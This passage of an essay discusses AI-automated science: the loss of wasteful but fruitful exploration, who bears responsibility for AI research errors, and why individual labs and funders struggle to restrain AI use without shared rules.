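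Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi fear that automation will make science too efficient, according to Kellogg Insight's summary of their essay in *Science*. Different groups repeat one another's work, fail and go off in odd directions, and some discoveries come from this apparent waste. A system built to optimise would cut this waste and might produce more results while exploring less. In principle, a good enough system could explore widely on purpose, a point Heidari and Mohseni make about the similarity of AI-generated ideas. But someone has to pay for the failed attempts, and companies and funders usually want fewer of them. The problem would then lie with whoever funds the research, and better AI would not solve it.

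### Who is responsible for a mistake

Even a very good system will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an AI-run study finds that a pesticide is safe, a regulator approves it on that basis, and people fall ill. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists three conditions for holding someone responsible: they had control over the outcome, had a duty regarding it, and are the kind of being that can bear responsibility. The AI controlled the study but does not meet the third condition. The researcher had a duty, but may have had no real control if the analysis was too complicated to check.

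Hosseini and colleagues describe a responsibility gap that can arise when researchers delegate their work to AI. They compare a researcher who delegates this way to a driver who falls asleep while the car steers itself. People who lacked training or could not have checked the results are not fully responsible for them, so possibly nobody is. Whistleblowers have exposed some of the worst cases of research misconduct, and delegation could leave fewer people with the skill and courage to report it.

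Resnik and colleagues would close the gap by holding the people who use these systems responsible for them. Users would have to supervise the system, disclose what it did, and deal with questions and corrections after publication. Under US rules, recklessness can already lead to a finding of research misconduct, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to do research with AI without reviewing the output. They compare a user to a parent who should have been watching when their three-year-old broke a plate in a shop.

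That is fair when closer supervision would have prevented the mistake. If the AI is a far better researcher than its supervisor, even careful supervision might not have helped, and the rule would work more like insurance, with whoever chose to use the system held responsible for its mistakes. The rule could still be a good one because it discourages people from publishing what they cannot check. But a person who accepts the blame may be no more able than anyone else to explain what went wrong. The same problem applies to the "AI guarantor" whom Hosseini and colleagues would add to research teams, since the role is useful only if the guarantor understands the work. Responsibility therefore depends on the understanding that Heidari and Mohseni want to protect.

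Resnik and colleagues also consider a study in which the AI did so much that no person qualifies as an author. Their answer is that people should have contributed more. If machines do research better, this could mean adding human work only so that someone qualifies as an author. It would be simpler to let a person vouch for a study without claiming to have done it. Togelius, who in May 2026 had Claude Code produce a whole paper from a single prompt, favours ending anonymity so that people answer for what they submit (Togelius, 2026, in *Where we're at*).

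### Whether anyone can hold back alone

Suppose a field has 100 laboratories, and all of them benefit equally from the skills that any one of them preserves. A laboratory that has its students do analyses by hand bears the whole burden and gets a hundredth of the benefit, while its rivals publish more and win grants it would otherwise have won. This is why Trotta fears that students, scientists and institutions will feel trapped in an arms race, and why Heidari and Mohseni doubt that researchers can keep to their recommendations while institutions reward speed and volume.

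A researcher with a permanent job can still exercise some restraint, but most others need rules that bind their competitors too. Chirag Shah (2026), in *In defense of (human-led) science*, expects that human-led research will need deliberate commitment from institutions, and funders who value the process as well as the output. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to ask every applicant how the team will keep understanding its work. They want hiring committees to read a few chosen papers and look at what a candidate's students went on to do. Ottino and Uzzi want governance built into automated research before a "stampede" to be first makes reform impossible, according to the blog Questions Considered, which quotes their article in *American Scientist*.

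Jimenez and colleagues take it as settled that someone will develop AI scientists. This prediction is probably right, but it is not a reason to build them. It does mean that a group that abstains gives up its influence over how others build them.

AI companies are the hardest to hold to rules because they don't depend on grants or journals. Heidari and Mohseni can only offer a standard for judging them, which is whether the way they release results helps the community understand them. Including proofs that a computer can check helps, but releasing results faster than anyone can examine them does not. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October included such proofs, but it was also too fast for anyone to keep up with.

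Scientists have agreed to limit their own research before. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had settled on safety rules. But only a small number of laboratories could do those experiments, while anyone with a subscription can run a research agent in private. A ban on automated research would therefore be very hard to enforce. Universities can, however, enforce a requirement that doctoral students analyse unfamiliar data in front of their examiners, because the examiners only have to see what the student can do.
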